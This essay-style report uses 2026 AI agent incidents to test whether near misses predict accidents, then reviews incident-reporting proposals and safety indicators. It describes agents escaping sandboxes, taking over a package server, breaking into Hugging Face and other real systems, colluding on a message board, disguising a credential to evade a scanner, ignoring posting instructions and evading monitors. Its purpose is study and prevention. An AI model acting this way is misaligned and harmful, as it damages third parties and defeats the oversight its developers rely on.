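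This apparent close match is a poor test of the scores. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for two-thirds of the total. If every score were three times too high, the chance of at least one accident would still have been about three in ten. The period since 1980 is even less informative. Its 16 significant precursors have a combined score of about 0.06, and none ended in core damage. Even if those scores were ten times too low, the chance of no accident would still have been better than even.

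Seven of the 57 entries on the list concern Davis-Besse, and no other reactor has more than three. Six of the seven date from 1985 or before, so anyone who ranked reactors by number of entries in 2001 would have put Davis-Besse first, a year before workers found the hole. Precursor counts did better here than collision alarms did for Washington. But this is one case, chosen because of what happened there, and the latest of the six earlier entries was 17 years old when workers found the hole. Three of those six events came within four months of the reactor's first start-up, and none involved corrosion of the lid.

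The list would have been much less helpful before Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977 a pressure relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, turning a manageable fault into an accident. The Davis-Besse event has the lowest score on the list, 1 in 1,000. An analyst working down from the top would have reached the most relevant warning last, though one accident isn't enough to prove that the score was wrong.

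## Warning events before the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

The time between a warning and an accident was much shorter at OpenAI than it had been for the stuck valves at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. On 26 May 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research systems got onto the internet through a route the company had meant to keep closed. (An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and using other software.) On 11 July, 46 days later, agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched their old logs and found more events, some from April. These records allow a rough test of whether smaller events gave warning.

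### The breach and the conditions behind it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, which were computers sealed off from everything except a package server inside the company, where they could fetch software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents used a flaw in this server to reach the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

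Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. It began less than three days after the first message, so a safety indicator reviewed once a quarter would probably have been checked too late to give warning.

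The shared server was one latent condition, and a set of probably impossible tasks was another. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible.

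Most agents with a hopeless task still did none of this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from that group, nearly three-quarters of the group never appeared there.

### The events by date

| Event | Happened | Developer found it | Disclosed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
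| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Test machines open to the internet |
| OpenAI's long-running model posts publicly against instructions | By about June | Soon afterwards | 20 July | Sandbox; checks on single actions only |
| OpenAI agents use strangers' Hugging Face accounts | 26 May | Staff saw some internet access at about that time | August | Loose limits on web access |
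| Agents reach Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | To the government, 10 September | Isolation of agents, on California's account |
| OpenAI agents take over the package server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, takeover recognised on 5 July | August | One login shared by many agents |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | The package server again; impossible tasks |
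| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | September | No automatic stop |
| Agents probe Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch AI noticed | 16 November | Instructions never to give up |

The developers discovered the earlier events late. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for at least 85 days. The government received a report of the Medicare access 84 days after it happened, two months after the Hugging Face breach. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that Australian government websites were among the targets.

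The breach itself came to light faster, mainly because Hugging Face was monitoring its systems. It detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic's models entered three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed.

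The table is incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that Meta also said in the weeks after the breach that its models had hacked real systems during testing. A Google test in May belongs in the same group. As of 10 July, the developers had publicly disclosed none of the events in the table. The long-running model's post was visible to everyone, but only OpenAI knew that the model had disobeyed an instruction by writing it.

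### What OpenAI's staff saw in time

OpenAI's own staff saw several precursors to the breach as they happened, which is the strongest evidence that the company missed a series of them. In late May an internal team watched an agent use a message board on the package server and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the board and moving through the network, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

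On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the server. The next day, responders found that agents had gained full control of it. The responders took the server offline, removed the shared login, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way through the rebuilt server.

The repair fixed the flaw but didn't address what had led the agents to look for one. James Reason complained in 1990 about managers who fix only the item named in a report. This repair is a good example, although the responders were working quickly and fixed the flaw properly. Incident response leaders didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating, even though the staff who handled the June alert had identified the message board eight days earlier. At Washington's airport, too, different offices had each held only part of the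 relevant information.

OpenAI had a further warning from a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, an office messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. On another task, the model disguised a login credential to get past a scanner.

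OpenAI acted on these events. It paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. When staff replayed old cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI restored access some weeks before 20 July. However, its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on staff who used models for coding, with less attention to research tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model it paused was the one that led the July attack.

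California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" but rejects the broader charge of neglecting safety. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI also objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a risk that every large developer has.

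I think Bonta is partly right. By 7 July it was foreseeable that agents with the same kind of tasks would try again to get out through the same server, because they had already done so. It was harder to foresee that they would choose Hugging Face. Agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, but OpenAI doesn't say that anyone knew this before the breach, and it has found no evidence that the two episodes are connected.

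### What only the searches found

The opposing view is that the series exists because developers went looking for it afterwards. This is clearly true of Anthropic. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure and had found all three cases by the next day. Nobody there had known about them before.

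In each case the prompt told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude took credentials, reached several hundred rows of that company's data, and carried on after recognising that the system was real. In another case it published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran. In the third, a newer model broke into a company's web application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

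These cases involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Until then it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and it doesn't give the sample's size. A random sample of 1 percent would have had about a 6 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six. A 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance, and a 95 percent chance would have required reviewing about 39 percent of all runs. Testing the machines' connection beforehand would have found the fault, however rarely a run went wrong.

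According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in early April. That month it also froze changes to its training tasks and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Its staff wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. The company concedes that this search for latent conditions overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran. The earliest intrusions also happened in April.

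Hindsight also shaped OpenAI's list. Its first entry is a file that an agent wrote to the package server on 20 April, which would have meant nothing to anyone at the time. OpenAI searched millions of old runs with methods it had improved because it now knew what to look for.

### Whether a count would have helped

Counts of incidents vary widely by source. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) found five cases in the July and August disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. California alleges that OpenAI alone had made 27 losses of control public and had told investigators of more than 80. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that in September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. These totals cover different things, and none shows whether agents were misbehaving more often.

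Rates are also hard to compare. Cross reports that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. That is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate, but the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and Anthropic's figure counts only break-ins.

To test whether a count of small events predicts serious ones, researchers would need to check whether developers with more small events later had worse ones. They would also need to know how often similar events led to nothing worse. According to The Decoder, METR argues that outside investigators would need to search the training data to find out how often similar incidents had happened there. Nobody has published such a comparison between developers, so the 2026 record can't establish that the count is predictive.

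The content of the warning events was more useful than their number. Agents that couldn't do their task looked for a way around it in OpenAI's May events, in at least two of Anthropic's three cases and in the July breach. This pattern fits Hale's narrower version of the common cause hypothesis, though investigators who already suspected impossible tasks were likely to notice them.

In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is better evidence of a cause than anything in the incident logs, but it comes from one developer, one model and simulated targets.

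Unlike a near miss at an airport, the small events before the July attack may have helped to cause it. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that agents did so more often as one training run went on. If the small events did contribute to the attack, preventing them was worthwhile whether or not their number predicted anything.

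### Accidents and near misses

Most of the events in the table were accidents, because someone outside the developer lost control of data, accounts or machines. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases were clearly accidents, and the use of strangers' accounts on 26 May was a smaller one. An agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May was a near miss in which the barrier held. The long-running model's public post was also a near miss. The barrier failed, but the result happened to be harmless, with a few people in a programming contest borrowing the post's idea.

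The takeover of the package server is harder to classify. It was an accident for OpenAI, where it caused an outage, but a near miss for everyone outside the company. The alleged total of more than 80 losses of control includes both accidents and near misses, since a loss of control need not involve a successful attack.

The July breach can itself count as a near miss for something worse. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, but the company reported that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets. Nobody can yet score the chance of a worse outcome the way the NRC scores a precursor, so calling the breach a warning shot is a judgement.

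### What the developers changed, and what happened next

After 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package server from its research sandboxes and stopped all use of the model that had led the attack. It has since added separate layers of network isolation and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the people who developed the monitoring knew what they were looking for. Staff also received an alert in June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

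Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and built a program that blocks agents' escape attempts and alerts a person. It now asks its partners to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to tell the model not to use the internet, since a statement that it has no access may be false. These steps address the faults behind its three cases quite directly.

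The 20 September event was an early test of OpenAI's changes. An agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, detection had improved greatly since the spring, but the decision to stop the run was still too slow.

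A month later, a research company called Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task and told them never to stop trying, to see how far they would go. On 20 October about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research institute, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one. By then OpenAI had published its account of how impossible tasks and persistent agents led to the July breach.

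## Proposals for near-miss reporting in AI

By 10 July 2026, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly disclosed any of the escapes its agents had made since April, so neither company could learn from the other's escapes. Several groups want developers to share reports of such events, and some model their proposals on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation.

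### The limits of press reports

Kris Shrishak, who works on technology policy at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed in 2023 that companies building or using AI systems report near misses, so that others could learn how a serious incident had been prevented. He suggested aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach as a guide. He objected that existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, which don't prevent incidents.

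In *Message Incoming*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) discuss two catalogues of AI incidents, one from the Responsible AI Collaborative and the other from the OECD. They think such catalogues probably contain only a small fraction of incidents, and that these two are better suited to holding companies publicly to account than to government analysis. The undercount is probably largest for near misses, because journalists rarely hear about events that harmed nobody.

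Companies could submit reports themselves, but they have contributed little. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

### What SAFE would require

On 27 July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that develops open security tools for AI. On 4 August the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the group's draft of a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and asked for comments. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the drafters came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. Hugging Face was the victim of the July breach.

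The alliance had more than 120 members by then, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). This is a serious gap, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were behind most of the events that developers disclosed that summer. All three companies back Akrites, the Linux Foundation's project for repairing open-source software, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*, so they aren't avoiding the foundation itself. They may have stayed out because the alliance also promotes open models, which compete with theirs.

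Under the draft, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes it, members would have to report any case in which an AI system:

- enters or exploits somebody else's system without permission;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

They would also report "certain near misses". A company couldn't excuse itself by arguing that the model had thought it was in a simulation.

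The deadlines are short. Cybersecurity Dive and Axios give these:

- as soon as possible: notify the affected organisation;
- 72 hours: notify customers whose data may have been exposed;
- four business days: send SAFE a confidential report;
- 30 days: publish a preliminary factual report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it;
- 90 days: give an update on repairs.

Members would also have to preserve evidence, which THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists as prompts, tool calls, logs, credentials, model and safeguard versions, human approval records and a complete timeline. SAFE's analysts would look for recurring failures across companies and recommend controls. For break-ins to real systems, these might include blocking all network connections by default, having someone independent check the isolation, and stopping an agent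 automatically when its permitted scope is unclear. All three address weak points in the 2026 events.

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's system, and he compared the harness, the software through which an agent acts, to a flight recorder. NASA's system relies mainly on people's written accounts, not recorders, but combining the two makes sense for AI because a log of an agent's commands is more complete than a pilot's memory.

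### SAFE applied to the events of 2026

If SAFE had existed in July, and its deadlines ran from the day a developer recognises an event, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have met its deadline for a confidential report. OpenAI identified its models as the source of the Hugging Face breach on Monday 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Anthropic found its three cases by Friday 24 July and disclosed them on Thursday 30 July, the fourth business day after that.

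The draft might have mattered more for the takeover of OpenAI's package server. Staff recognised the takeover on Sunday 5 July, so a report would have been due by Thursday 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face. But the server belonged to OpenAI, and the takeover would have counted only if the "certain near misses" included it. Even then, SAFE would have had two days to understand the report and warn other members, whereas NASA gives its analysts five working days to read a report.

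Deadlines also don't help with events that nobody has noticed, such as Anthropic's intrusions, which its staff discovered only when they searched old logs. Under SAFE's third reporting rule, the duty to report begins when the operator becomes suspicious, so an operator who investigates less has fewer suspicions to report. OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to agents on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

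Companies exploit gaps like this. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that required companies to report stolen data but exempted encrypted data. Companies failed to report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

The definition of a near miss matters even more, because it determines how many reports SAFE receives. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said near misses would be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes the story of an agent that tests a boundary and fails. He is probably right, but there may be a great many such agents. Uber monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to SiliconANGLE. If one session in 1,000 included a blocked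 attempt to exceed permission, Uber alone would have about 73,000 near misses a year, more than half the number of reports that NASA expects from all of American aviation.

A workable rule would probably need to be narrower, such as one covering events in which an agent got past one barrier and only the last one held, or in which only luck prevented harm. Members could report the rest as totals, along with the number of sessions, so that SAFE could calculate rates.

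### SAFE and aviation compared

| Feature | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | NASA, which does not regulate airlines | An exchange run by its members, with governments as observers |
| Protection from penalties | The FAA waives fines and suspensions for many accidental violations | None |
| Removal of identities | NASA removes names before it stores a report | Confidential reports, but companies also publish their own findings |
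| Public lessons | Open database and monthly bulletin | Recommendations, tests and detection rules, where appropriate |
| Outside means of checking | Radar, flight recorders and other people's reports | Mostly the reporting company's own logs |

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once worked for the United Nations, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the SAFE draft lacks a recipient for reports like NASA, a public body with no commercial interest and no power to punish. He once entered restricted airspace by mistake after another radio call blocked part of a controller's message, and he reported himself to NASA because he trusted it. He wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, but he doesn't want governments to run SAFE.

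The drafters' answer is that no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings. On 2 September the Linux Foundation took over governance of the whole alliance, and Nvidia stepped back. This addresses the worry that Nvidia would run it, but not Accascina's point, because the Linux Foundation depends on fees from technology companies. Having a public body receive the reports isn't enough either. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on the aviation one, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

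The lack of protection from penalties seems to me the larger problem. SAFE would give companies no legal protection for what they disclose. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned newsletter item, points out that a claimant's lawyers could demand the records that members must preserve. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which mentions how many losses of control the company had made public, may make lawyers elsewhere less willing to recommend openness.

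Nvidia's security staff are more optimistic. Julien Soriano, the company's deputy head of information security, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But he hears mostly from people who want to join. Because cybersecurity firms already exchange information about threats, the alliance hopes that companies will share too, though companies have less to lose when they report an attack by a stranger than one by their own model.

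Wei and Heim explain that few reporting systems manage both to promote learning and to hold companies to account, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs. The SAFE draft combines them. It promises learning without blame, yet it requires a company to publish an account of its own failure within 30 days and leaves everyone free to sue. Justin Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity after the summer's disclosures.

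Lawmakers could copy aviation more exactly, however, with a waiver as narrow as the FAA's, which excludes accidents. It could protect reports of near misses while leaving AI companies fully liable for break-ins. This would suit the purpose because companies can most easily hide events that harmed nobody outside the company.

Anonymising reports would be harder in AI than in aviation. NASA receives thousands of similar reports a month, so a report about a misread chart could come from almost any pilot. Only a few companies can run more than a thousand agents on their own unreleased model, and their competitors would recognise most detailed reports even without a name. Accascina suggests keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons, with narrow and temporary exceptions. He adds that the company involved shouldn't be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

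Flores also points out that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray whether or not the pilot reports it, while outsiders usually learn of an AI agent's escape only if the developer discloses it. He cites an agent of the Chinese company Alibaba that escaped during training. A cloud firewall detected the escape, but the team assumed it was an ordinary security incident until it matched the firewall's timestamps with its own training records. The team described the escape in a research paper, but according to Flores the press didn't report it for months. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That is true, but because companies would choose what to report, the share of incidents reported would still be unknown.

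Outsiders have some view of events that reach them, as Hugging Face did in July. The draft also invites hosting and cloud providers to join, which might be its most useful feature. If providers independently reported 20 intrusions by agents and developers had reported five of them, the developers' reporting rate would be about 25 percent. The estimate would not apply to escapes that stay within a company's own network, where no provider could see them.

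In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. The alliance doesn't appear to have adopted a final version or begun collecting reports by December 2026.

### Reports from users and researchers

Most people who use AI work outside the companies that build it, and several designs would collect what they see. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that the designer of any such system has to make:

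1. whether it aims at learning or accountability;
2. who sends and who receives reports;
3. whether it covers safety, security or rights;
4. whether it accepts hazards and near misses or only harm;
5. whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
6. who may know the reporter's identity;
7. what the recipient does with a report.

They found no single best answer but recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. In the pesticide system, for example, farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres all contribute, because each sees a different part of the harm.

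FLARE-AI, which its developers released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, lets anyone report a problem with a general-purpose AI system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain the need for it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards will often defeat another's, so a researcher who finds such a trick may need to tell a dozen organisations. Filling in all their forms could take a day or more.

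A researcher using FLARE-AI fills in one form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The software then identifies the developers, security bodies and databases concerned and produces a machine-readable report. Researchers don't have to decide whether they have found a "vulnerability" or an "incident", which is sensible because the 12 existing systems that Zhu and colleagues surveyed used incompatible categories. The OECD is also working on a common framework. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on its website, reports that standards bodies are considering building on the framework, but that it lacks information needed for security incidents.

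FLARE-AI mainly collects reports of latent conditions rather than near misses, because a safeguard that a researcher can defeat is a weakness whether or not a criminal has exploited it. It would not have caught the faults in OpenAI's package server, which no outside researcher could test. In the demonstration, only a few participating organisations receive reports directly.

The Federation of American Scientists' June 2024 proposal is closer to NASA's system. Croxton and colleagues want Congress to fund a voluntary national hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but doesn't regulate companies. Reporters could remain anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff, and those who shared their reports would get better access to other people's. Employees would be protected from retaliation. This might bring in accounts like those of the controllers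 at Washington's airport, whose concerns never left their own agency.

Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year, roughly three to eight times NASA's contract cost for its whole system. They based the range on the budgets of two other government programmes rather than on the work of reading reports, so the real cost could be quite different. Congress doesn't appear to have created the hub.

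In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) draw on reporting in medicine as well as transport. The Stanford researchers propose that AI developers, and the businesses and people who use their systems, report "adverse events", the medical term for harm that follows a treatment, because some risks depend so heavily on context that tests before release will miss them. They argue that the reporting system has to reward those who report, handle large numbers of reports and fit into existing government systems, and that it could help turn voluntary promises into enforceable rules.

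This design suits harm that is spread thinly over many users, such as a chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous medical advice. It is less suited to the escapes of 2026, because most of them happened during developers' tests, before any customer was involved. SAFE is the only one of these proposals drafted with such events specifically in mind.

### Legal duties to report

In July 2025 Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI, while California and New York had only proposed bills. Both states have since passed laws. Most reporting duties in the EU and the two states begin when someone is harmed.

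The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that escapes but is stopped before any of these happen doesn't meet the definition, so the Act doesn't require companies to report near misses. Wei and Heim call the definition somewhat ambiguous, and a company could argue about whether copying private code is serious harm to property.

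California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: theft or misuse of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which can be a near miss, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. Developers must report incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

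OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised a login credential to get past a scanner, might fit the fourth description, but only if OpenAI itself decided that its model's behavior showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the other escapes caused no physical harm and involved no obvious deception of the developer, so they would probably fall outside the law.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It covered failures of controls, escapes of model weights and models acting without a user's request, if these gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, probably covers near misses only when they involve deception by a model. However, it gives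 developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California.

Other industries also tend to limit compulsory reports to serious harm. Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and that researchers agree these systems shouldn't punish people who report themselves. But American mines and nuclear plants must report some events that harmed nobody, and the best evidence linking near misses to later deaths comes from the mines. A short compulsory list for AI could start with any unauthorised connection from a test to the internet, which would be easier to define and harder to dispute than a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

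### Whether any scheme has changed practice

There is no published evidence that an AI reporting scheme has led a company to change how it works. SAFE is a draft, FLARE-AI is a demonstration, and the other two designs have not been built. The closest evidence is a disclosure, which no scheme required, in which OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach. It led Anthropic to search its own records and find its three intrusions.

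This is a good argument for sharing, since one company's report led to the discovery of another's hidden accidents within days. But that report described a famous break-in, and every developer would have read it anyway. A near-miss scheme would have to prompt the same response to incidents like the May escapes, when an agent reached the internet with little consequence. The best way to find out whether it does would be to record which members checked their own systems after each SAFE warning and what they found.

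## Leading indicators for AI developers

An AI developer can look for its own latent conditions without waiting for an industry-wide reporting scheme. It can measure how its models behave in tests, whether its safeguards work, and how well the organisation is run. For a house fire, the equivalents are how often somebody leaves a hot pan unattended, whether the smoke alarm works, and whether anyone is responsible for changing its battery. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers published many figures on model behaviour, fewer on safeguards, and almost none on how organisations are run.

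### How models behave in tests

Testers often measure how often a model exceeds its permissions. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models stood in for the outside world, so no real system was at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2 percent of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented identities and used them to dispute accurate security reviews.

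OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives a different figure for AISI's evaluation: 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. The two figures may cover different runs or count different actions, so combining them would be a mistake. The system card also reports that when AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs, a 30-fold drop.

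AISI had left out the same simple barrier in July, when agents attacked real targets during one of its tests. OpenAI writes that AISI hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet, and that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

OpenAI's tests rank the two models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer to some of the hardest ExploitGym problems in test equipment outside the task. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Both results could be right, because OpenAI's target was inside the test equipment and AISI's targets were on a simulated internet. But anyone who wants an indicator of whether a model stays within its limits has to choose between the two tests, and nobody has published evidence about which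 one better matches later incidents.

Another common measure is how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published a set of tests for scheming and a way of counting such remarks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied both to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, along with some tests for cheating. The model mentioned being tested in 1.2 percent of runs in one group of tests and 26.8 percent in the other, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. When Apollo tested Astra in 2026, the share was 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and 50.6 percent at Astra's highest setting. A rise in this figure is a reason to trust the other tests less, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes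 a test.

### The state of safeguards

OpenAI says it now monitors all work in which Astra uses tools, including training, testing and customer use. Its internal monitor alerts people who can stop the work. The share of agent activity that a company monitors is a good leading indicator in some ways, because the company can calculate it easily and before anything goes wrong. Before July, this measure would have shown the gap in OpenAI's monitoring of research tests.

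Monitoring an agent doesn't guarantee catching its bad actions. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning, which its monitors read, contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Suppose a monitor covers 60 percent of an old model's activity and catches 90 percent of the bad actions it sees, or 54 percent of the total. If the company then monitors all of a new model's activity but catches only half of its bad actions, coverage rises while detection falls from 54 to 50 percent.

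The British regulator's method for chemical plants pairs a measure of each activity with a measure of its result. A developer could likewise publish its monitoring coverage next to the share of deliberately planted bad actions that the monitor catches. OpenAI already measures that share for monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both.

Some measurements of safeguards come from outside companies. Gray Swan, which tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. It estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.0 percent for Sol. Stating the number of attempts matters because an attacker who fails once can usually try again.

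### The condition of the organisation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the best published scores for organisations. It grades twelve companies' safety frameworks, their documents about managing catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, though Anthropic scored 75 percent and three others scored 25 percent. Seven of the twelve scored 0 percent for internal audit.

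These scores rate documents, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, so a company would score badly if its framework didn't mention its good auditors. A staff questionnaire, such as Tripod Delta or a safety climate survey, would measure working conditions more directly. No AI developer appears to have published the results of one.

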